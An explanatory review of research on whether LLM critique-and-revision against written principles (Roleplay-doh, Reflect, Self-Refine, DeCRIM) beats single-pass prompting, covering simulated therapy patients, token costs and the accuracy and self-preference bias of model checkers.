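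*Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients with cognitive impairments such as poor memory or attention. When GPT-5 played both patient and therapist, human judges rated Roleplay-doh's patients 3.78 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 3.32 for patients from a direct prompt. For training value, the scores were 3.72 and 3.40. But the judges recognised the intended impairment in 68% of conversations with either method. When people played the therapist, they recognised it in 70% of conversations with Roleplay-doh and 60% with the direct prompt.

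This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the checks, because the direct prompt had neither. Another baseline, PATIENT-Ψ, gives the model a structured account of the patient's beliefs and habits of thought and has no rewriting step. It scored 3.83 for authenticity and 3.96 for training value, so a better description of the patient achieved at least as much as principles with checks. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which changes a smaller model's internal activity as it writes, scored highest.

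Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) came closest to testing the method with and without its checks. In *PatientHub*, a software framework that brings together 16 patient simulators, they added self-evaluation and rewriting in the style of Roleplay-doh to PATIENT-Ψ, running on GPT-4o. They also added an estimate of how much the patient trusts the therapist, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50 conversations under each condition from 1 to 5.

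| | Supportive therapist, PATIENT-Ψ | With both additions | Dismissive therapist, PATIENT-Ψ | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the patient's psychology | 3.94 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| Appropriate resistance | 2.44 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.28 |
| Useful signals for a trainee | 3.14 | 3.46 | 2.70 | 3.30 |
| Naturalness | 3.04 | 3.66 | 3.94 | 2.96 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.08 | $0.15 |

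The patients became more resistant and gave trainees more useful signals, but did not fit their psychological profiles any better. They also sounded much less natural with the dismissive therapist. Sabour and colleagues treat these as differences in behaviour rather than improvements, because LLM judges can disagree with experts about realism.

The framework also includes a version of Roleplay-doh. Unlike the original, it checks each reply against only one principle, picked at random, according to PatientHub's documentation page, *RoleplayDoh*. For a patient with five principles, the median in the original study, each principle would be checked in about one reply out of five. Anyone who wants to repeat the original evaluation would do better to start from the code and data that Louie and colleagues have released, and to give single-pass prompting the same style instructions as the rewrite.

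## Do other studies find that critique and revision beat a single pass?

Louie and colleagues tested principle-adherence prompting on 90 replies from one model. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues tested the same basic sequence by comparing 3,000 drafts from three models with the final responses. Checking and rewriting reduced violations for all three models. Studies with newer models or tougher baselines have found smaller gains, and some have found losses.

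### How Reflect works

Reflect uses the same model for up to three calls per response:

1. The model receives the whole constitution, with an instruction to conform to every principle, and writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and scores it from 1 to 5 on each principle, without giving reasons.
3. If any score is below 3, it receives the draft again with the low-scoring principles. It reasons about what is wrong, writes a critique and then writes a new response.

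In Reflect, one badly followed principle triggers a rewrite, just as a single "no" does in Roleplay-doh. But the model scores each principle as written, without splitting compound principles into questions, marking principles N/A or adding its own criteria. Reflect therefore tests whether it helps to check a draft against every principle and rewrite it if it fails one. It can't show whether yes/no questions or the applicability check help.

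The study's baseline is the draft from the first step, which is what single-pass prompting would have produced. Any difference between this draft and the revised response therefore comes from the rewriting, not from chance variation between separate drafts.

### Violations before and after

Bell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or 2025. They took 500 prompts from each of two datasets built to draw out harmful answers, one of single questions and the other of longer conversations.

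The researchers gave each dataset its own constitution of principles that the models had not been trained to follow. The 12 principles for the single questions include using gentle humour, offering a poetic framing and considering consequences for seven generations. The 10 for the conversations include mentioning major events in US history and never refusing outright. GPT-4.1 scored every response from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

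| Model | 12 principles, draft | 12 principles, after Reflect | 10 principles, draft | 10 principles, after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

All six reductions are statistically significant. The smallest, for Mistral on the first constitution, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.65 percentage points.

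These rates are shares of response-and-principle pairs, so a low rate can still leave many faulty responses. With 12 principles, Claude's drafts broke an average of 5.7 each and its final responses broke 1.6. GPT-4.1 mini's average fell from 0.9 to 0.4, or about two violations in every five responses.

GPT-4.1 mini's average score on the first constitution hardly moved, rising from 4.55 to 4.65, even though its violations fell by more than half. The reason is that violations were rare to begin with. Reflect removed them from 4.27% of the pairs. If each of those pairs gained 2.3 points and nothing else changed, the average would rise by

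0.0427 × 2.3 ≈ 0.098,

which is the whole of the observed gain. An average over thousands of mostly good scores can hide the failures that a deployer most wants to prevent, so the violation rate is the better measure here.

### What the judge's scores leave out

To check the judge, Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to score some of the responses. The judge agreed with people on whether a response violated a principle 89% of the time for the conversations and 81% for the single questions, about as often as people agreed with one another (85% and 80%).

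However, high agreement is easy to reach when violations are rare. Two raters who each flagged a random 10% of pairs would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

The judge's scale is also almost identical to the one the model uses to score its own draft. A rewrite that raises the model's own scores will therefore tend to raise the judge's scores too, whether or not a person would notice an improvement. Bell and colleagues add that the judge probably rates responses higher when they mention each principle explicitly. That might help explain why Mistral, a small model, had the fewest violations in its drafts under the first constitution.

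One of their examples shows how a response can follow a principle more closely but become less useful. A student asks for more ways to take notes in lectures. Claude's draft describes four methods, with instructions for each. Claude gives the draft a 2 on the principle of prioritising local context and community resources, then rewrites it. The new version recommends campus workshops, tutoring centres and libraries under every method, but leaves out most of the instructions. It also drops the draft's only historical remark, although another principle calls for major events in US history.

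The judge scored adherence to the constitution, not general quality, so it could penalise the missing history but not the missing instructions. A simulated patient could have the same problem if its reply followed every principle but was less useful to the trainee.

### What the extra tokens buy

On the first constitution, Reflect used five times as many tokens as single-pass prompting, and the full loop of the adapted Self-Refine used 28 times as many. Even one round of the adapted Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect did, though Bell and colleagues call the two methods' violation rates comparable.

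The table shows what each step up in cost achieved for GPT-4.1 mini, calculated from the published averages.

| Change of method | Extra tokens per response | Violations removed per 100 responses | Extra tokens per violation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass to Reflect | 2,975 | 51 | 5,800 |
| Reflect to one round of adapted Self-Refine | 3,560 | 19 | 18,400 |
| One round to the full loop | 13,467 | 5 | 256,000 |

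Removing the last few violations takes a very large number of tokens, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious they are. Using 256,000 tokens might be justified to fix dangerous medical advice, but not to add a missing joke.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the prompts differ too. Reflect uses the same prompts for every constitution. For the Self-Refine adaptation, the researchers wrote example critiques to suit the constitution and told the model to score strictly, keeping top marks for outstanding responses. They had first tried Self-Refine nearly unchanged, but its feedback sometimes drifted towards helpfulness and harmlessness and away from the principles. Stricter scoring may account for part of the adaptation's lower violation rate.

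Another way to spend more is to use a larger model. Bell and colleagues ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the first constitution:

| Model | Average score, draft | Average score, after Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.85 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.55 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.10 | 4.61 |

Reflect helped the smallest model most, raising its scores slightly above those of the middle model's drafts. But the unchecked drafts of the largest model, GPT-4.1, scored higher than either smaller model's checked responses. GPT-4.1 was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing. Even so, a deployer should try a single pass with a better model before paying for several calls to a weaker one.

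A deployer who expects to keep the same principles for a long time can also do the rewriting once and train a model on the results. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 responses that Reflect had revised. With no constitution in its prompt, the model averaged 4.60, compared with 1.68 before fine-tuning. A deployer who does this gives up the freedom to change the principles from week to week. Bell and colleagues also note that Reflect can produce worse responses with a model fine-tuned this way than with an ordinary one.

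### When there is little to fix

With the familiar principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the full loop of the adapted Self-Refine raised GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate from 0.27% to 0.53%, probably from four violations to eight. A rise that small could easily be chance, since a sign test gives a p-value of at least 0.125 however many violations the two sets share. The loop used 58 times as many tokens as a single pass, and the result is better read as a failure to help than as proof of harm.

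There is still a good reason to expect harm when drafts are nearly perfect. Let *v* be the violation rate in the drafts, *r* the share of those violations that the method repairs, and *h* the share of compliant pairs that it breaks. The new violation rate is

*v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)*h*,

so the method helps only if *vr* > (1 − *v*)*h*. Suppose that it repairs every violation, so that *r* = 1. At the 7.7% rate for the unusual principles, it still comes out ahead if it breaks one compliant pair in 13. At 0.27%, it must break fewer than one in about 370. A method that was useful on the first constitution could therefore do damage on the second without becoming any worse at rewriting.

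Reflect's scoring step is meant to limit this damage by leaving good drafts unchanged. It also saves money, since a draft that passes needs no third call. With the familiar principles, Reflect used 3.7 times the tokens of a single pass instead of five times.

Bell and colleagues later repeated the comparison on five open models in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. They used a simple choice between keeping and revising the draft, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The general principles came from surveys of what people want from AI, and the medical and financial ones came from published professional standards. The table shows the change in violation rate from checking and rewriting, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

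| Model | General principles | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | −2.85 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −1.83 | +0.41 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −1.60 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −1.02 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | −1.61 | −0.24 |

These changes are calculated from each method's published difference from a third method, so they have no significance tests, and the smallest are probably noise. With the general principles, every model improved or stayed level, but the gains were much smaller than in the original study, which used deliberately strange principles. In medicine, three of the five models did slightly worse. Qwen's medical drafts appear to have contained no violations, so rewriting could only introduce them.

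Across the tests, Mistral revised 98.7% of its drafts and Qwen revised 21.0%, but Qwen improved far more on the general principles. On average, the checks used 3.6 times as many tokens as a single pass.

### Effects on factual answers

Rewriting answers to include humour and history might also make correct answers wrong. Bell and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 mini the 12 unusual principles while it answered two standard question sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics).

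| Test | No principles | Principles in the prompt | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 questions | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| MMLU, 500 test questions | 87.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| MMLU, 285 development questions | 87.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Accuracy in mathematics didn't fall. On the MMLU test questions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, or nine questions, but the whole drop appeared when the principles were added to the prompt. Checking and rewriting didn't lower it further, and on the development questions they reduced the number of correct answers by only one. The risk to factual accuracy therefore seems small, at least for answers that a model can give in a word or a number.

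### Asking for improvement without criteria

In Roleplay-doh, the version that simply asked GPT-4 to evaluate its draft mostly tied with single-pass prompting. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on a larger scale. It tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, and a response passed only if GPT-4.1 answered yes to all of them.

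The models could revise their first answers up to four times. Without seeing the checklist, they barely improved, with changes in pass rate ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%.

Lee and colleagues then showed two of the models the checklist when asking them to revise, without saying which items they had missed:

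| Model | First answer | After one revision | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no checklist | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no checklist | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came with the first revision, which supports the single rewrite used in Roleplay-doh. When the researchers revealed only half of the missed items, the models fixed those but struggled with the rest, which suggests that models seldom find faults that no criterion covers.

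The size of the gain is weak evidence about principle-adherence prompting. The models wrote their first answers without the checklist, whereas in Roleplay-doh and Reflect the model already has the principles in its prompt when it writes the draft. A first answer written with the checklist would surely have included some of the improvement. The researchers also based most of the checklists on reference answers, so some items probably revealed part of the solution.

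### The same budget spent on more drafts

A method that uses five times the tokens should be compared with other ways of using five times the tokens. The simplest is to generate several drafts and keep the best. *Reflect* doesn't include such a baseline, so its results can't show whether critique is a good use of the extra tokens or whether any extra computation would have helped.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared Self-Refine with majority voting on mathematics questions. Three small Qwen2.5 models answered 150 questions from each of two test sets. Under Self-Refine, a model wrote a solution and then criticised and rewrote it three times. In majority voting, the model solves the problem several times from scratch and the most common answer is chosen. For each question set, Mirzaei measured how many tokens Self-Refine generated and estimated how well voting would do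 with the same number.

| Model and test | One solution | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Voting scored highest in all six settings, and three of the differences are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In five settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single solution, although its three rounds of criticism used about five times as many tokens.

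Mirzaei counted only the tokens that a model generates. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also counts the tokens it reads, and estimates the computation for each call as

2 × (number of parameters) × (input tokens + output tokens).

This makes critique look more expensive, because the model has to reread its drafts and criticisms.

The result doesn't transfer directly to principles. Two simulated patients' replies will almost never match word for word, so the best draft can't be chosen by counting matching answers. A person or a model has to choose it, and Mirzaei found that small models choose badly. The two smaller models did 5 to 17 points worse when they picked the best of their own eight solutions than when a vote among the same eight decided. For the largest model, the gap was only one or two points and could have been chance.

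The original Self-Refine also improved results least on mathematics, because models can rarely detect their own mathematical errors.

Which approach should win depends on why drafts fail. If a draft follows every principle with probability *p*, and each draft is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.6, at least one of three drafts complies fully 94% of the time, and the only remaining problem is to recognise it. But if a model overlooks the same principle every time, *p* is close to zero and more drafts won't help. A rewrite can help, because the critique identifies the missed principle. Reflect's gains were usually largest on the principles that the drafts followed worst, which suggests that many of the drafts' failures were of this repeated kind.

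Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, compared the two approaches on written rules. They wrote 103 rules for five uses of a chatbot, such as telling stories to children and planning travel, and collected 1,500 prompts, two-thirds of them risky. Every method had the relevant rules in its prompt. GPT-4.1 then marked each rule yes, no or N/A for each response. A response that broke any safety rule scored 0. Otherwise its score was

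0.3 + 0.7*b*,

where *b* is the share of the other applicable rules that it followed. A safe response that followed seven out of ten would score 0.79.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, score | Tokens generated | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 51.0% | 946 | 44.5% | 798 |
| Best of 15 drafts | 53.2% | 14,231 | 47.7% | 12,205 |
| Self-Refine, 15 rounds | 58.0% | 37,626 | 35.2% | 34,199 |
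| TPO, 15 responses in total | 58.8% | 21,583 | 48.0% | 16,917 |

Self-Refine clearly beat the best of 15 drafts with Qwen. With Llama, it did much worse than a single pass, mostly because the final responses followed far fewer of the rules unrelated to safety. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker writing and the lack of an outside score to correct it. Fifteen rounds also give a weak model many chances to make a response worse, and the single rewrite in Roleplay-doh or Reflect would do less damage.

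The comparison was not quite fair to either method. Self-Refine generated more than twice as many tokens as the 15 drafts did. A general reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer, chose among the drafts, and it didn't select for following the rules. With Qwen, its choices barely changed the safety score. A better baseline for principle-adherence prompting would apply the same yes/no questions to several drafts and keep the one with the fewest noes.

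TPO samples several drafts, ranks them with the reward model and revises them using written feedback. It scored highest of the four methods with both models, so sampling and critique may work better together than either does alone.

Qwen3-14B can also reason privately before it answers. In that mode, a single pass scored 57.3% with 1,550 tokens, nearly matching 15 rounds of Self-Refine with about a twenty-fourth of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues then added prompts inside the reasoning that directed the model first to the content rules, then to the safety rules, and finally to an audit of all the rules. The score rose to 62.9% with 1,832 tokens, higher than any method that used separate calls.

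## How much depends on the accuracy of the checker?

A rewrite can repair only the faults that the checker finds, and it can spoil good drafts that the checker wrongly rejects. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the checker's accuracy matters by pairing one writing model, Mistral 7B, with several checkers. Mistral 7B is a small open model from 2023, so its scores are out of date, but the differences between the checkers are still informative.

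### How DeCRIM works

DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine") handles a request with several constraints. In one example, a user asks for a Twitter post that mocks humanity in a funny, mean tone and has no hashtags. GPT-4 Turbo ended its post with "#NoTagNeeded", and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral also included hashtags.

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. A decomposer, which can be the same model, lists the constraints in the request.
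3. A checker decides whether the answer meets each constraint. If it meets them all, the user receives it.
4. Otherwise, the model rewrites the answer with the help of the checker's feedback. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to ten times.

Ferraz and colleagues tested it on two sets of requests. RealInstruct contains 302 requests that real users sent to AI assistants, with an average of 3.5 constraints each. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses to these. IFEval contains 541 artificial requests with constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding a certain word. A response passes only if it meets every constraint. The baseline was single-pass prompting with an added sentence telling the model to make sure it followed all the constraints.

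| Who lists the constraints | Who checks | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | Nobody | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% (−1.6) | 60.1% (0.0) |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained to check | 80.5% (+3.7) | 60.8% (+0.7) |
| Correct list supplied | Mistral | 78.5% (+1.7) | 62.3% (+2.2) |
| Correct list supplied | Mistral, trained to check | 82.4% (+5.6) | 64.9% (+4.8) |
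| Correct list supplied | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% (+8.1) |
| Correct list supplied | The scorer itself | 93.7% (+16.9) | 80.4% (+20.3) |

When Mistral checked its own answers as well as rewriting them, its results did not improve. Ferraz and colleagues attribute this to poor feedback, which led the model to rewrite good answers and leave bad ones unchanged. With the trained checker, 11 more answers passed among the 302 real requests, but only about four more among the 541 artificial ones. The checker was trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers to the real requests (RealInstruct), so some of the larger gain may come from the checker and the scorer applying similar standards.

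The row with a correct list and an untrained Mistral checker is closest to principle-adherence prompting, where a counsellor supplies the principles and the writing model checks itself. The gains there were about two points, which may be slightly inflated because the researchers reported each version's best-scoring round.

In the last row, the system that scored the responses also did the checking, so it couldn't miss a violation that counted. These results are therefore an upper limit on what better checking could achieve. Once faults were identified, Mistral fixed about 73% of the failed responses on RealInstruct and 51% on IFEval.

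With a checker that good, rewriting isn't necessary. Ferraz and colleagues had Mistral write a fresh answer whenever the checker rejected one. With the scorer as checker, fresh answers gained 16.0 and 21.6 points, about the same as rewriting. With Mistral as checker and the correct list, fresh answers lost 0.3 and 0.6 points, while rewriting gained 1.7 and 2.2.

### Did the responses get better overall?

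The researchers also had Prometheus 2, an open model trained to judge general quality, compare each revised response with its first draft. With the trained checker and Mistral's own list, the revision was better in 37.1% of cases on RealInstruct and worse in 22.0%. On IFEval, it was better in 17.1% and worse in 29.5%.

Even with a perfect checker, revisions on IFEval lost more of the comparisons (30.6%) than they won (20.4%). Ferraz and colleagues attribute the decline to constraints that were difficult or impossible to meet, which caused many revisions. Some constraints, such as writing everything in capitals, probably also make text less pleasant to read.

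Revision can also improve quality while reducing adherence. When Mistral checked its own responses on RealInstruct, its revisions won 36.7% of the quality comparisons and lost 22.4%, even though fewer responses met all their constraints.

### How accurate were the checkers?

To measure the checkers directly, Ferraz and colleagues collected 982 pairs of a response and a constraint, and labelled each one by hand. The response met the constraint in 81.4% of the pairs, so a checker that always answered yes would be right 81.4% of the time without catching a single violation. A more useful measure is the F1 score for violations. If *P* is the share of the checker's noes that are correct and *R* is the share of real violations that it catches, then

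F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A checker that never answers no scores 0.

| Checker | How it judged the constraints | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | One at a time, no reasoning | 11.4% |
| Mistral | One at a time, reasoning first | 21.9% |
| Mistral, trained to check | One at a time, reasoning first | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | All together, reasoning first | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One at a time, no reasoning | 54.8% |
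| GPT-4 Turbo | One at a time, reasoning first | 65.5% |
| Two paid annotators | One at a time | 66.9% and 75.9% |

On RealInstruct, more accurate checkers produced larger gains. With the correct list, checkers that scored 21.9%, 39.5% and 65.5% produced gains of 1.7, 5.6 and 16.9 points, respectively.

Judging constraints singly and reasoning before the verdict both helped GPT-4 Turbo. Roleplay-doh's checker does neither.

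Even people often disagreed about whether a response met a constraint. Agreement was 0.61 among the two annotators and an expert (Krippendorff's α) and 0.44 between the two annotators alone (Cohen's κ). The counsellors who judged Roleplay-doh agreed even less.

### When does rewriting help?

The break-even formula for Reflect combined finding a fault with fixing it. Separating them shows what the checker contributes. Let

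- *v* be the share of drafts that break at least one principle
- *m* be the share of those faulty drafts that the checker misses
- *r* be the share of the caught drafts that the rewrite repairs
- *a* be the share of compliant drafts that the checker wrongly flags
- *b* be the share of needless rewrites that introduce a violation.

Rewriting repairs *v*(1 − *m*)*r* of all drafts and damages (1 − *v*)*ab* of them, so the share of faulty responses falls by

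*v*(1 − *m*)*r* − (1 − *v*)*ab*.

Suppose that 20% of drafts are faulty, the model repairs 70% of the faults it hears about, the checker flags 40% of good drafts, and one needless rewrite in ten does damage. If the checker misses 30% of the faulty drafts, the fall is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.098 − 0.032 = 0.066,

which leaves 13.4% of responses faulty. If it misses 80%, the repairs shrink to 0.028 while the damage stays at 0.032, and the share of faulty responses rises slightly to 20.4%. With these numbers, the checker has to catch at least 23% of the faulty drafts to break even.

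If only 5% of drafts are faulty and everything else is the same, even a checker that catches every faulty draft does slightly more harm than good, because it repairs 3.5% of all drafts and damages 3.8%. For a strong writing model, false alarms can therefore matter more than missed violations.

A false-alarm rate of 40% may look extreme, but a long constitution can easily produce one. The earlier calculation of false alarms assumed independent mistakes on 2% of the questions. At 5%, the chance that a compliant draft gets at least one no is

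1 − 0.95ⁿ

for *n* questions. That is 23% for five questions, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain drafts, which would make the total lower. A deployer could also require a second no before any rewrite, though this would miss more real violations.

### Error rates of newer checkers

Few studies publish both kinds of error, but the LIFT study by Goldstein and colleagues gives enough detail to calculate them. People labelled 305 pairs, each made up of a constraint and a piece of text, and several open models judged the same pairs. In one condition, the judge saw the whole request and the whole document. In the other, it saw only the text the constraint covered and a short description of the task.

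The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a constitution with one question, again assuming that rewriting repairs 70% of caught faults and that 10% of needless rewrites do damage.

| Checker | What it saw | Violations missed | False alarms | Faulty after rewriting, from 20% | Faulty after rewriting, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Whole document | 95% | 10% | 20.1% | 5.7% |
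| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 87% | 1% | 18.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Relevant text only | 37% | 42% | 14.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Relevant text only | 64% | 17% | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Relevant text only | 38% | 32% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant text only | 58% | 3% | 14.3% | 3.8% |

When given the whole document, both models accepted almost everything. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly failed to find the relevant passage, not to judge it correctly. Changing what the judge saw made more difference than changing the judge, so a deployer who checks long responses should split them up before paying for a better checker. Replies from a simulated patient are already short, so splitting them would probably help less.

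The best checker also depends on how many drafts are faulty. When 20% are faulty, Qwen3 32B does slightly better than Gemma because it catches more violations. When 5% are faulty, only Gemma leaves fewer faults than it started with, because it rarely rejects good text. The figures for Qwen2.5 32B with the relevant text probably overstate its false alarm rate. The researchers chose the sample partly by that model's own verdicts, and nearly half of the verdicts in the sample were "no", which may be more than it would normally give.

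### Are models better at judging responses than at writing them?

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research and found no successful demonstration of self-correction on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning for it, or on unusually suitable tasks. Ferraz and colleagues see their results with Mistral as further support for this view.

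Bell and colleagues take the opposite position in *Reflect*. They argue that models are better at noticing when their responses violate principles than at writing compliant ones, and that the sceptics mostly studied mathematics and facts. Principles might be different because a model more or less has to redo a calculation to check it, but only has to read a response to check whether it contains a joke. A model that is writing also has to handle the content and a dozen principles at once, while a checker works with finished text.

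Reflect's results with GPT-4.1 mini give some support to this argument. If all the repairs came from principles the model had flagged, it must have caught at least 55% of the violations the study's judge found. In the follow-up study, however, Mistral 7B revised nearly every draft, so any improvement can't have come from distinguishing good drafts from bad ones.

Being better at judging than at writing isn't enough. Suppose a model writes compliant responses 80% of the time and judges responses correctly 85% of the time. Nearly all of its wrong verdicts could still fall on the faulty drafts, where they do the most harm. This is quite likely when the same model does both jobs, because its violations are cases it has already got wrong.

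Tests with newer models support parts of both positions. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to compare their responses with the requirements and improve them. The table shows the share of IFEval constraints the models met.

| Model | Single pass | Reasoning before answering | Reflecting on the answer |
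|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 82.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.5% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.8% |

Reflection beat a single pass by about six points with each model, which contradicts the strongest form of the sceptics' claim. However, just reasoning before answering also produced most of that gain. Zhao and colleagues also reran DeCRIM with GPT-4o for up to six rounds, and it met 86.2% of the constraints. DeCRIM did worst on conflicting constraints, where fixing one often broke the other.

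The models in RefineBench barely improved on their own, perhaps because its requests, unlike IFEval's, don't state the criteria. When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had failed, most large models passed more than 90% of the problems by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Large models therefore mainly had trouble finding their mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gained only 28.7 points, so small models also had trouble fixing them.

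Written principles reduce that problem but don't remove it. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3 32B to draft a response, review it against the stated constraints and revise it if necessary. Of 631 faulty drafts, the model flagged and revised only 18%. It succeeded in 62% of those revisions, so it repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts. In the formula, *m* is 0.82 and *r* is 0.62. If 20% of drafts were faulty, the procedure would reduce the total number of faulty responses only if it damaged fewer than about one good draft in 36.

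*SEQUOR* (2026), a test of whether models keep following constraints over long conversations, reports the most optimistic result. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had models write two answers to each pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Four open models then judged the answers, and the paper concluded that models can judge adherence reliably. But deliberate violations are probably much easier to spot than accidental ones. A model told to ignore a two-sentence limit may write ten sentences, while one that tries to follow it and fails may write three. The judges also weren't checking their own drafts.

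According to *MCJudgeBench* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether judges verify individual constraints accurately, or whether their verdicts stay the same when only the prompt's wording changes.

### Shared blind spots

When one model both drafts and checks a reply, it can make the same mistake twice. If GPT-4 counts four lines as short, it may write four lines and then answer yes to "Is the reply short?" Checking in a separate call doesn't help, because the model still applies the same wrong standard.

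Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with 12 models that judged one another's responses and their own. They used IFEval because a program can determine the correct answer to each question. For each judge, they calculated

(share of its own failures that it passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

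A ratio of 1 means the judge treats its own responses the same as other models' responses. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, although only two of the results were statistically significant. The larger of these was 1.30, for Qwen3 235B. If a checker with that ratio missed 30% of another model's violations, it would miss 39% of its own. In the worked example above, the higher miss rate would leave 14.7% of responses faulty instead of 13.4%.

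On programming problems, where models judged whether code would pass a particular test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so both error rates in the ratio are probably small. Still, an accurate checker can be much less accurate on its own work.

Hiding who wrote a response does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges seem to prefer the kind of answer they would write themselves. Presenting the draft in Roleplay-doh's checking prompt as someone else's rather than GPT-4's own would therefore make little difference.

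### Separate, trained and code-based checkers

An obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Zhao and colleagues compared the verdicts of three kinds of checker with those of three human experts on 1,000 constraints. The figures are the share of the checkers' verdicts that were correct.

| Type of constraint | Same model | One other model | Code where possible, otherwise a separate model |
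|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.4% | 71.2% | 100% |
| Formatting | 82.1% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| Including keywords | 89.3% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Meaning | 85.6% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Logical rules | 81.2% | 82.8% | 89.4% |

Changing to another model raised accuracy by only one to three points. The mixed system did better even on meaning and logic, where it also relied on a model, so the choice of judge or its instructions must matter too. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different companies was at least as accurate as any of the five alone. The vote also reduced, but did not eliminate, bias towards the members' own responses. A panel of five would need five times as many checking calls.

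Training can improve a checker more than this. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and the F1 score of its checks rose from 21.9% to 39.5%. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to verify their own solutions to reasoning problems became much more accurate at this and better at judging other models' solutions.

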